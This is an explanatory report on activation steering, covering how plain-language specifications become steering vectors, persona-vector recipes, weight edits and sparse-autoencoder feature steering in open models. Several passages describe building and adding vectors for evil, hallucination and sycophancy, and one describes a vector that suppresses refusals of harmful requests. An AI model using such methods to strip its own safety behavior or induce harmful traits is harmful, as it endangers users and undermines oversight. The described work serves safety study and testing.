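# Automatically Translating Behavioral Specifications into Internal Interventions in Language Models

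## What it means to turn a description into an intervention

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes as it runs, without altering its trained weights or the user's text. At first, researchers built each change by hand. Newer methods take a plain-language description of the desired behavior, such as "answer concisely" (the *specification*), and automatically work out the change that should produce it (the *intervention*). Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), often from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families. These results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell.

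### From "answer concisely" to a shorter answer

Turning a description into a changed output usually takes five stages. The process starts with the description. The second stage is to find material that connects the description to the model's internals, either example texts that do and do not show the behavior or existing internal features whose labels match the description. The third is to use this material to produce a direction, which is a list of numbers to add to the model's own internal values. A person or a program then chooses where to add the direction and how strongly. The last stage is to check that the output changed as intended and that nothing else suffered much.

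Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, followed these stages for conciseness with Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. They copied a set of ordinary requests and added a phrase such as "The answer should be brief" to each copy. They ran both versions through the model, recorded its internal numbers at the last token of the input, and subtracted the numbers for the plain request from those for the request with the phrase. They then averaged these differences over many requests, which removes most of what is specific to any one request and leaves what the phrase contributed. Finally, they rescaled the average to length one to get their direction for conciseness.

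Then they added the direction, at several strengths, while Phi-3 answered requests that mentioned no length at all. One request was for a movie plot involving a dream, fist fighting and superpowers:

| Strength | Sentences in the answer | Words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

Across 50 requests, the answers also got shorter as the strength rose. In the bottom row, at strength 40, the model answered a request for a plot with a single sentence about a girl who saves her village. The last stage matters because a word count doesn't measure whether that sentence would satisfy the person who asked.

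Stolfo and colleagues still did part of the translation themselves, choosing the phrases about brevity and setting the strengths manually. A fully automatic method has to supply both from the description, and reading the description literally can go wrong. For requests like "do not use the word *step*", the same method gave a vector that made the forbidden word more likely, probably because the instruction mentions the word. Stolfo and colleagues got the effect they wanted by building a vector for *including* the word and subtracting that vector.

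### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text by predicting one token at a time. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 42 in Gemma 2 9B). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's list to another's, and a second part, which works on each token's list separately.

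Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result to the stream without overwriting it, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. The *activation* at a given token and layer is the list of numbers the model has computed there.

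Since layers communicate by addition, an outsider can join in by adding something too. The basic edit is

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation at some token and layer, v is the *steering vector*, and α is the *strength*. Every later layer then reads h' where it would have read h. The addition also tends to last: as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. A negative α pushes the other way, so a vector for brevity can in principle also make answers longer.

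If v has length one, α is the distance the edit moves the activation. Whether that distance is large depends on the model and layer, so a reported α means very little without them. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the average length of the residual stream at the layers they steered and got 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 403.3 for Gemma 2 9B. An edit with α = 10 is therefore longer than the average activation in the Llama model but only about 2.5% of the average length in the Gemma model.

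Bhandari and Wade's results also cast some doubt on the progression in the table above. They built a verbose-versus-terse vector for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the length of step-by-step reasoning. They could shorten it by only 12–30%, depending on the model, before the output failed abruptly, typically because the model ended its reply without writing anything. Stolfo and colleagues used different models and tasks, and they edited every token position, while Bhandari and Wade edited only the last one at each step of generation. Any of these differences could explain the gap in results. Steering does not reliably give gradual control even over conciseness, which is one of the easier behaviors to measure.

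### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

The obvious alternative to steering is to write "answer concisely" in the model's instructions. A prompt also changes activations, but it does so through the input, by whatever route the model learned in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on example answers, which in effect produces a new model. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) places steering between the two. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can switch it off for the next request. It also has a numerical setting for its strength, which prompting lacks, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes. A user can write "very concisely" but can't know in advance how much "very" will change the answer.

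It is less clear whether steering can produce behavior that no prompt can. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues suspected that it can in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They imagined a model that had learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians from training text that was never both eloquent and mathematical. A model that predicts this text accurately gives eloquent mathematics a low probability, so there may be no prompt that elicits it. Adding activations for eloquence and mathematics at the same time might elicit it, but they did not test this conjecture in that form.

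*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) starts from a working steering vector and searches for a string of tokens that produces the same activations when appended to the input. The paper reports that such a string almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that makes a model answer in German. For a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, the match was only partial under the stricter of two measures. So at least some steering effects can be produced through the input, though a string found by optimization is very different from a sentence that a user would think to type.

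Prompting is the natural alternative to a method that starts from a description, because the description can already be used as a prompt. In this comparison, called the *prompting baseline*, researchers put the specification in the instructions and leave the activations unchanged. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) puts the target behavior directly into the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of steering methods, has a second language model write a fuller prompt from the description, with examples if useful. The choice of prompt matters because an intervention that beats a bare instruction may still lose to a well-written one.

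### From hand-made directions to tools that take a description

Wu and colleagues trace the subtraction of averages to 2016 work on image generators, and the proposal of steering vectors for language models to 2022. In 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that one pair of prompts could be enough. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model that was completing "I hate you because", and the model produced a declaration of affection. In 2024 researchers such as Stolfo and colleagues were averaging over many pairs, but a person still decided what each pair should contrast. Late that year, a description alone became enough. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting and editing models, launched a service called Ember in December 2024, according to Contrary Research. Its Auto Steer mode looked for suitable features and strengths from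 "just a short prompt". Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* presents steering with features as an addition to prompting, useful where prompting falls short. In 2025 Sun and colleagues trained a network to translate descriptions into interventions.

### Three routes from text to intervention

**Contrastive examples.** This route automates what Stolfo and colleagues did. A language model turns the description into two sets of texts, one that shows the behavior and one that does not, and the steering vector is the difference in means:

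v = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses this recipe for 53 personality traits. The model under study answers questions under an instruction to display the trait and again under the opposite instruction, and the averages are taken over all the tokens in its responses. For "answer concisely", one instruction would ask for terse answers and the other for long-winded ones. The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, which may include more than brevity.

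**Feature selection.** In this approach, the directions exist before anyone writes a description, and translation means searching for features that match it. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It supplies thousands of features, each with a direction and often a short text label. Goodfire gave "conciseness" as an example of a feature, and its *Quickstart* lists three ways to look for one: describe the goal and leave the rest to Auto Steer, search the labels by meaning, or compare two sets of texts. Auto Steer combines several methods. According to Sprejer and colleagues, it generates contrasting examples, finds the features that distinguish them, optimizes a target value for each, and returns a short list of features with their values. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a write-up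 of early experiments with the tool, explains that users only have to provide the description. Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 descriptions, including "Concise and direct".

**Trained text-to-intervention networks.** The remaining route needs no examples or search at the moment of use. Sun and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of an intervention on another network. It takes a specification such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and a request such as explaining how to sort numbers, and returns a steering vector. The best version also takes the activations of the steered model as input, so the same specification gives a different vector for each request. They trained it on about 16,000 descriptions, and the most important test uses *held-out concepts*, which are descriptions absent from the training data. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) departs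 further from the basic formula. Its method, FLAS, moves the activation in a series of small steps, and a trained network computes each step from the description and the current activation. The length of this path sets the intervention's strength, and performance stayed stable over an eightfold range of lengths without tuning for each concept.

The routes differ in when they require work and in what limits them. Contrastive examples require new work for every description, but in principle they can serve any behavior that a language model can write examples of. Searching a dictionary is quick once somebody has trained and labeled it, but the search fails if no feature corresponds to the description. A trained network takes a lot of work to build and little to use afterwards, but only experiments can show how far it can be trusted on a description unlike those in its training data.

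### How researchers score the result

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, has become a common benchmark for these methods, and later work such as HyperSteer reuses its data and scoring. AxBench tested steering at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts drawn from the text labels of SAE features. A typical label is "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

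For every concept, they took ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of user requests unrelated to the concept. The steered model answered each one at 14 different strengths, in at most 128 tokens. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and computed the reported score only from the answers to the other five. This split prevents a method's score from being inflated by picking a strength that happened to suit the test instructions.

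OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then acted as an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades outputs, and gave each answer three separate scores, each 0, 1 or 2.

- The concept score rates how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- The instruct score rates how closely the answer relates to the request.
- The fluency score rates whether the text reads naturally.

Wu and colleagues first tried a single combined question, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added a fluency score because a steered model can otherwise score well with disconnected fragments that touch on both the concept and the request. They also had the judge write a short explanation before each score, which worked much better in their trials than asking for the number alone.

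The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose an answer clearly contains the concept (2), is only loosely related to the request (1), and reads well (2). Its overall score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. The gap is much wider when something fails outright. A fluent, relevant answer with no trace of the concept scores 0, 2 and 2; the ordinary average would be 1.33, and AxBench gives it 0. This is what should happen, since a model that nobody steered at all would produce many such answers.

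A single answer can thus receive only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so any average below 1 means that some answers got a zero. The prompting baseline, the best performer in the original study, averaged 0.894 over the four sites, so at least a tenth of its answers must have failed completely on at least one of the three counts.

"Answer concisely" would fit this test badly. The concept score measures whether something is present in the text, which suits a topic better than a manner of writing, and the 128-token limit cuts off a rambling answer before its length is apparent. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly criticizes AxBench for taking its concepts from feature labels rather than explicit definitions of behavior, and for not tailoring its requests to the concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and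 miss more abstract ideas. The instruct score measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong answer can get full marks.

Other studies have adapted the check to the behavior. Stolfo and colleagues measured conciseness by counting words, and had GPT-4o answer five yes-or-no questions about the quality of each response. Sprejer and colleagues had GPT-4o mini break each description into weighted criteria and graded the answers against them. They also tested the steered model on multiple-choice exam questions, which detects a loss of accuracy that AxBench's three scores would miss. Yang and colleagues extended this testing to 15 measures, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training).

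## Generating contrasting examples and averaging them into a vector

Writing contrastive examples by hand for every new description is slow. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this work for persona vectors, their term for directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The method can start from a single adjective, and later studies use it with small changes.

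### From an adjective to a direction

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ran the recipe for 240 adjectives, including *playful*, *poetic* and *acerbic*, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned themselves. They borrowed the adjectives and the test questions from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that a language model can take on. For each adjective, the process went like this:

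1. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, wrote a one-sentence description of how an AI assistant with the trait communicates. It also wrote a scoring rubric and five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message). One prompt in each pair demands the trait, and the other demands its opposite.
2. The target model answered 240 questions under each of the ten prompts. The questions are the same for every trait and range over opinion, ethics, technical explanation and everyday advice, so that no single subject dominates. This gave 2,400 answers per trait, half of them on each side.
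3. A judge model, Qwen3 235B, scored every answer against the rubric from 0 to 100. The pipeline threw out refusals. It kept answers to the positive prompts that scored 50 or more, and answers to the negative prompts that scored 50 or less.
4. The target model processed each surviving answer again, together with its system prompt and question, while the software recorded the residual stream at all 32 layers. At each layer, the software averaged the activations over the tokens of the answer only.
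5. The average over the positive answers minus the average over the negative ones gave one vector per layer.

The last step again takes the difference in means, averaging first over the tokens within each answer and then across answers. An answer of 400 tokens therefore counts for no more than an answer of 40.

The original description is used only in step 1. Every later step depends on how the writing model interpreted it, and the prompts often ask for more than the trait. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) builds vectors for seven traits to study automated tutoring and grading, and gives a sample instruction for each. The *sycophantic* instruction tells the model to agree with users "even if you have to compromise factual accuracy", so the positive answers are likely to contain errors as well as agreement. The *impolite* instruction asks for direct and blunt answers, which will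 probably also be short.

The choice of writing model seems to have only a modest effect. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) built vectors for the ten poles of the Big Five personality traits, such as *outgoing* and *solitary*. Either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or one of three small Qwen 2.5 models wrote the prompts, and the resulting vectors were used to steer Llama 3 8B. On a benchmark of personality expression, the vectors from Claude's prompts scored 9.60 and those from the smallest Qwen model's prompts scored 8.93. A simple prompt naming the trait scored 8.39, and fine-tuning scored 9.61. These traits are familiar to any language model, though, and a more unusual specification might require a more capable writing model.

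### A worked example

Suppose that a model's activations had only three numbers. Suppose also that the first tracked playfulness, the second the topic and the third brevity. (Single numbers in a real model rarely have such a clear meaning.) The model answers a question about cooking and a question about tax, each under a playful prompt and a serious one. Its playful answer about cooking has two tokens, with activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 2), which average to (4, 1, 2). The same averaging for the other three answers gives this:

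| | Cooking | Tax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful answers | (4, 1, 2) | (6, 3, 2) | (5, 2, 2) |
| Serious answers | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |

The vector is (5, 2, 2) − (1, 2, 2) = (4, 0, 0), which contains only playfulness. The topic cancels because both sets of answers cover the same questions. If we used only the playful answer about cooking and the serious answer about tax, the difference would be (4, 1, 2) − (1, 3, 2) = (3, −2, 0), and steering with it would also push the model toward cooking.

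Now suppose that the playful answers are shorter than the serious ones, and that this raises the third number in their average from 2 to 5. The playful average becomes (5, 2, 5), and the vector becomes (4, 0, 3), or (0.8, 0, 0.6) when rescaled to length one. At strength 10, it moves every activation by 8 toward playfulness and by 6 toward brevity, so the model's answers also become shorter, even though the user only asked for playfulness.

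Collecting more answers does not solve this problem. A thousand playful answers that are all short give a more precise estimate of (4, 0, 3). The judge does not solve it either, because the rubric asks about playfulness and a short playful answer deserves full marks. What helps is to balance the two sides, for example by keeping only pairs of answers of similar length. Another option is to build a separate vector for brevity, here b = (0, 0, 1), and remove the part of v that lies along it:

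v − (v · b) b = (4, 0, 3) − 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 0)

Both repairs work only if someone has noticed the difference in length. The subtraction can also remove too much in a real model, where the directions for two behaviors usually overlap. For example, if brevity is part of what makes a joke work, removing it weakens the joke.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes such a confound. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the vector comes from contrasting the model's successes with its failures. When most failures fall in one class, this contrast also captures the difference between the two labels, so the vector can push the model toward one label without improving its reasoning. The paper lists three ways to cancel the label direction: balance the classes within the successes and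 failures, remove the directions that feed directly into the output words, or swap the labels in the templates. Replacing the difference in means with principal component analysis, another standard way to extract a direction, did not help, and accuracy on pairs where one sentence did follow from the other fell to 44.2%.

Subtracting a second contrast vector can also remove some confounds. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) builds one vector from a model told to have a trait and another from a model responding to a user who has it, then subtracts the second from the first. This removes what the two vectors share simply because the trait is present in the conversation.

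### Judges, cut-offs and tokens

Studies that use the recipe differ in how much data they generate and who scores it. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) applies the recipe to the traits *evil*, *hallucinating* and *sycophantic*. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) uses it to build models with eight habits that could harm a person in a mental health crisis, in order to test protections against them.

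| | Data for each trait | Judge | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | 5 prompt pairs, 240 questions, 1 answer each | Qwen3 235B | 24 for every trait |
| Perin and colleagues | 5 prompt pairs, 20 questions, 10 answers each | GPT-4.1-mini | 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, 20 in Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Wu and Henriksson | 5 prompt pairs, 20 questions | GPT-4.1-mini | about halfway up each model |
| Chia and colleagues | 40 questions, 3 answers each | GPT-4.1-mini | searched for each trait |

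It is unclear how much data the recipe needs. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) varied the number of samples from 10 to 350 and found little change in its scores. However, it uses a different method that extracts several directions per trait, so the result may not apply to a difference in means.

The usual cut-off is a trait score of 50. Perin and colleagues, as well as Wu and Henriksson, also require a coherence score of at least 50, which keeps garbled text out of the averages. The trait cut-off is lenient. In the rubrics of Bhalla and colleagues, a score of 50 means the trait is "at least somewhat present", so a positive answer scoring 55 and a negative answer scoring 45 are both kept, although they hardly differ. *The Assistant Axis* instead keeps a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produce scores at least 50 points apart.

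Filtering removes very little for many traits. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes contrastive data for Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way, and between 96% and 99.6% of its candidate examples were acceptable for the traits *sycophantic*, *hallucinating* and *impolite*. Chat models usually follow instructions, and an instruction to be rude is easy to follow.

The exception is a trait that the model has learned to avoid. If fewer than five answers survive filtering on either side, the pipeline of Bhalla and colleagues builds the vector from the unfiltered answers instead. This happened for only one of the 240 traits, *evil*. Each side starts with 1,200 answers, so the model presumably failed to be evil in nearly all of the answers that were meant to be. The resulting vector rests mostly on answers that the judge did not consider evil, and if many of these were refusals, it may partly be a vector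 for refusing. Someone who later loaded it under the label "evil" could not tell this from the vector itself. This failure is awkward for a safety team, since *evil* is among the traits they would most want to measure.

The choice of tokens affects what a vector can contain. All four studies in the table average over the tokens of the answer. Wu and Henriksson also computed versions from the prompt but did not use them in their experiments. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write. The answer comes later, so its length does not enter the vector, although a plan to be brief still could. The answer is used only to let the judge, GPT-4o, decide whether to include the prompt.

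With either choice, the model has already read the instruction to be playful, both at the last token of the prompt and during the answer in step 4 of the recipe. The attention layers can carry information from the instruction to every later token, so some of the difference between the two averages may reflect being told to be playful. Running the answers through the model again without their system prompts would remove that part of the difference.

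### Templates, outside writers and the model's own answers

The recipe uses answers that the target model writes itself. Older and simpler methods fill in templates instead, which takes almost no effort, but the contrast is only as good as the template. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its pairs from templates. For formality, one side is a request for a professional email about a quarter's results, and the other is a request for a text message to a friend about the same quarter. The two requests also differ in medium, audience and probably length, and all of these differences can end up in the vector.

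Tighter templates avoid this. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) changes a single word, telling the model that it is honest or dishonest before asking for the capital of France. A person only has to choose the two words, and the activations for the two versions are about 95% the same, which leaves little room for confounds. But the data contains no behavior yet, because each version ends before the model answers, with "Paris" if honest and perhaps "Berlin" if dishonest. *AntiPaSTO* uses these pairs to train an intervention rather than simply averaging them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) instead adds the answer to a multiple-choice question, once with the option that matches the behavior and once with the option that does not. This isolates a choice between options, which may be quite different from the behavior in free text.

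A different model can also write both the positive and negative examples. AxBench does this, with a template that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reprints. The writer model receives an ordinary instruction and must work the concept into its response "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". The negative response answers the same instruction, so the topic cancels out, but the template practically encourages incoherence in the positive response only. Using a different model helps with traits like *evil*, because the data no longer depends on whether the target model will comply. If the same writer model produces both responses, most of its style should cancel out too.

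In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write pairs of answers for six behaviors. One answer in each pair showed the behavior and the other was neutral, whereas the persona recipe contrasts the behavior with its opposite. They used each resulting vector to recognize answers that show the behavior, by measuring how far an answer's activations lie along the vector, and to steer their Llama model toward the behavior. The recognition score below is F1, which is 1 when a detector finds every example and raises no false alarms. The steering score, which has a maximum of 2, combines concept, instruction and fluency as in AxBench.

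| Behavior | Recognition (F1) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Formality | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| Sycophancy | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| Mentioning goblins | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Cheerfulness | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.97 | 0.20 |

The recognition scores are nearly identical, while the steering scores range from good to almost useless. The recognition test is fairly easy, since GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the test answers. Even so, a vector that cleanly separates two sets of texts may not produce either kind of text when used for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found, across 50 behaviors, that the size of the gap between the positive and negative sides had no meaningful relationship to how well steering worked. Anyone who builds a vector therefore has to test it by steering with it and looking at the output.

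Vectors built from the model's own answers vary just as much in how well they steer. Feng and colleagues scored trait expression on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after steering at strength 2. *Careless* rose from 2.8 to 96.2 and *nervous* from 13.0 to 96.8, but *self-interested* only rose from 7.7 to 20.8. They attribute this small increase to safety training. *Dependable* had little room to rise because it started at 93.5.

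Reversing a vector to get the opposite trait can have side effects. Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B in both directions along each of their seven vectors while it answered school exam questions. All seven reversed vectors lowered the quality of the answers, including the one that should have made the model more factual. On the larger Qwen3-32B, none of the effects was statistically significant. This suggests that steering itself can worsen a small model's answers, whatever trait the vector represents.

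The recipe also needs adapting for models without chat training, which continue a text and may ignore system prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a character named Alex to such models as either cruel or kind, then adds a situation that begins with "If Alex". The model's continuation serves as its answer.

### Turning the vector into a change of weights

Adding a vector during generation requires software that can change the model's activations at every step. Perin and colleagues compute the same difference in means but use it to permanently edit the weights, without fine-tuning. The edited model runs on ordinary software, but the edit is no longer strictly an intervention, and an operator can't switch it off for one request.

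They edit the matrix W through which the attention part of a layer writes to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to take a matrix apart, gives

W = σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input direction r, multiplies the response by a gain σ, and writes the result along an output direction u. Perin and colleagues keep the input directions and the gains but replace every output direction with s, the steering vector rescaled to length one:

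ΔW = s qᵀ, where q = ±σ₁r₁ ± σ₂r₂ ± …

They choose each sign so that the average input from the contrastive data moves the output toward the trait. The new matrix is W + αΔW, which changes the output for an input x by α(q · x)s. This change always lies along the line of the steering vector, but its size depends on the input. Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. ΔW has the same overall size as W, so the strengths they chose (α from 0.03 to 0.05) change each edited matrix by 3% to 5%. In Llama 3.1 8B they edited 6 layers for *evil* and *sycophantic* and 17 for *hallucinating*.

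GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the edited models showed each trait, from 0 to 100. To test subtraction, Perin and colleagues used prompts that told the model to display the trait. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Evil | Hallucinating | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, no change | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Vector added by steering | 14 | 62 | 64 |
| Vector added by weight edit | 63 | 99 | 95 |
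| Prompts demanding the trait, no change | 95 | 98 | 92 |
| Vector subtracted by steering | 59 | 79 | 54 |
| Vector subtracted by weight edit | 0.5 | 2 | 15 |

On Qwen 2.5 7B, the weight edit was again far better than steering at adding *evil* (62 against 9) but no better at adding *sycophantic*. Adding traits changed Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by at most 0.15 points and lowered its accuracy on grade-school math problems by at most 3.7 points.

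The comparison somewhat favors the edit, which acts on several layers while steering acts on one. But when both methods were applied at layer 16, the edit still gave a better balance between the trait and exam accuracy. For adding a trait, Perin and colleagues picked the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70. The *evil* edits barely passed, with 70.6 on Llama and 70.9 on Qwen. GPT-4.1-mini both filtered the data and judged the results. On tests with fixed answers, the effects on Llama were in the expected direction in 11 of 12 cases, but much smaller than the changes in the judge's scores. The edit that raised the judge's hallucination score from 17 to 99 lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 37.6% to 35.0%.

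Edits can also be added together. Subtracting all three traits from Llama at once brought every trait score below 2 and slightly raised math accuracy, from 77% to 79%. Subtracting the three steering vectors instead left trait scores of 17, 56 and 28 and reduced math accuracy to 55%. However, the combined edit made answers to the sycophancy questions less coherent, with a coherence score of 61.

The single edits show that the three vectors overlap. Subtracting only *hallucinating* from Llama lowered the score for *evil* from 95 to 26 and the score for *sycophantic* from 92 to 51. On Qwen, it suppressed *evil* slightly more than the *evil* edit did. The effect was not symmetric, since subtracting *evil* from Llama left *hallucinating* at 94. One explanation is that the *hallucinating* edit covers more layers and is therefore a bigger change. Another is that the negative prompts for all three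 traits produce much the same careful, honest assistant. Whatever distinguishes that assistant from the evil, dishonest and flattering ones would then enter all three vectors.

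## Finding dictionary features that match a description

Using a dictionary of features may avoid the unwanted traits that a difference in means can include. If the translating program turns up a feature for playfulness and leaves the feature for brevity alone, the answers should become playful without getting shorter. But the program has to find the right feature first, and turning it up may still have unexpected effects.

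### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder reads an activation h and computes one number for each feature:

z = ReLU(Eh + a)

Here E is a matrix and a is a list of offsets, and the SAE learns both in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list z gives the value of every feature at this token, and a feature is active if its value is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these values:

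ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, penalizes inaccuracy. The second term penalizes feature activity, and β sets the balance between the two. The second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. For example, *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters* (Farhang, Erickson and Yue) reports that Goodfire's dictionary for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features, of which an average of 91 are active per token. The residual stream at that layer has only 4,096 dimensions.

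The loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one recognizable thing, because a model probably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to store them in overlapping directions. A wide dictionary with few active entries could separate those concepts. Goodfire calls this an intuition with limited evidence outside toy models, although many features are recognizable.

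The training text also determines what the dictionary contains. Goodfire got the most useful features for steering a chat model from a large collection of real chats. Features learned from web pages transferred less well, perhaps because a chat model stores decisions about style on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which web pages lack. Goodfire then removed features it considered harmful, mostly ones about graphic criminal content. These and dead features, which never activate, together made up about 30% of the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, according to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. A safety team that wanted to suppress such content would therefore have found few relevant features in the public version, though researchers could ask for the full one.

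Which dictionaries steer best is not settled. In Goodfire's experience, narrower and sparser ones do. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) compared sparser and less sparse dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and found little difference.

### Setting a feature to a value

To edit a feature, the software runs the encoder, replaces the feature's value with a new value c, and runs the decoder. The reconstruction is never perfect, so passing it on to the next layer would disturb the model even if nobody had changed a feature. The software therefore computes the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, before the edit and adds it back afterwards. Only the term for the edited feature, number i, has changed, so everything else cancels out:

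h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

This is the basic steering edit, h' = h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and the strength α varies from token to token. Suppose a feature for jokes has the value 2 at one token and 7 at the next. Setting the feature to 10 at both tokens adds 8 times its direction to the first activation and 3 times its direction to the second. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler edit, which adds the same multiple of the direction at every token, whatever the feature's current value.

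Goodfire let users choose any c between the largest value in its labeling data and the negative of that value. The encoder never outputs negative numbers, but a negative c pushes the model away from what the feature represents.

When Goodfire's researchers tried many such edits, some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. They suspect that the model builds some features up over several layers, so an SAE at one layer catches only part of them. Many features also had "echoes", near-duplicates that are active on similar text. Turning up one feature was normally enough to add a behavior, but preventing a behavior often meant setting several features to negative values. A specification like "do not flatter" may therefore need more features than "flatter" does, and a search that stops at the single best match could fail.

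### Labels and what they leave out

Training identifies each feature only by a number. To label the features, Goodfire collected passages that activated each one, some strongly and some weakly, and had Claude describe what the passages had in common. Goodfire checked the labels by having a language model use them to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. In a harder version, the model had to pick the passage that activated the feature out of four, with the other three taken from features with similar labels.

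These checks measure whether a label predicts when a feature is active. Steering requires knowing what turning the feature up does, which can be different. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that a label may name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". For example, some of Goodfire's most influential features are active on punctuation or special tokens. Claude tended to label them as being about those tokens and missed what the model stores there. If one of these features made the model write formally, a search for "formal" would not find it.

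Labels can also be wrong about when a feature is active. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a Gemma 2 feature first labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Further tests showed that it responds to informal French in discussions of that kind. Searching the labels for "informal French" would have missed this feature, and someone who used it to get more text about technology might have got French instead.

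Their system found the better label by experiment. A language model proposes a label, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, and measures the actual activations. It then revises the label based on the mistakes and tests again. Sometimes no single label is best. For one feature, "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" did about equally well, so the system flagged the feature as having several meanings.

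After up to four rounds, a revised label scored best for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are less impressive than they look, because with four revised labels competing against one original, a revised label would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The French example is more convincing evidence that the revisions help.

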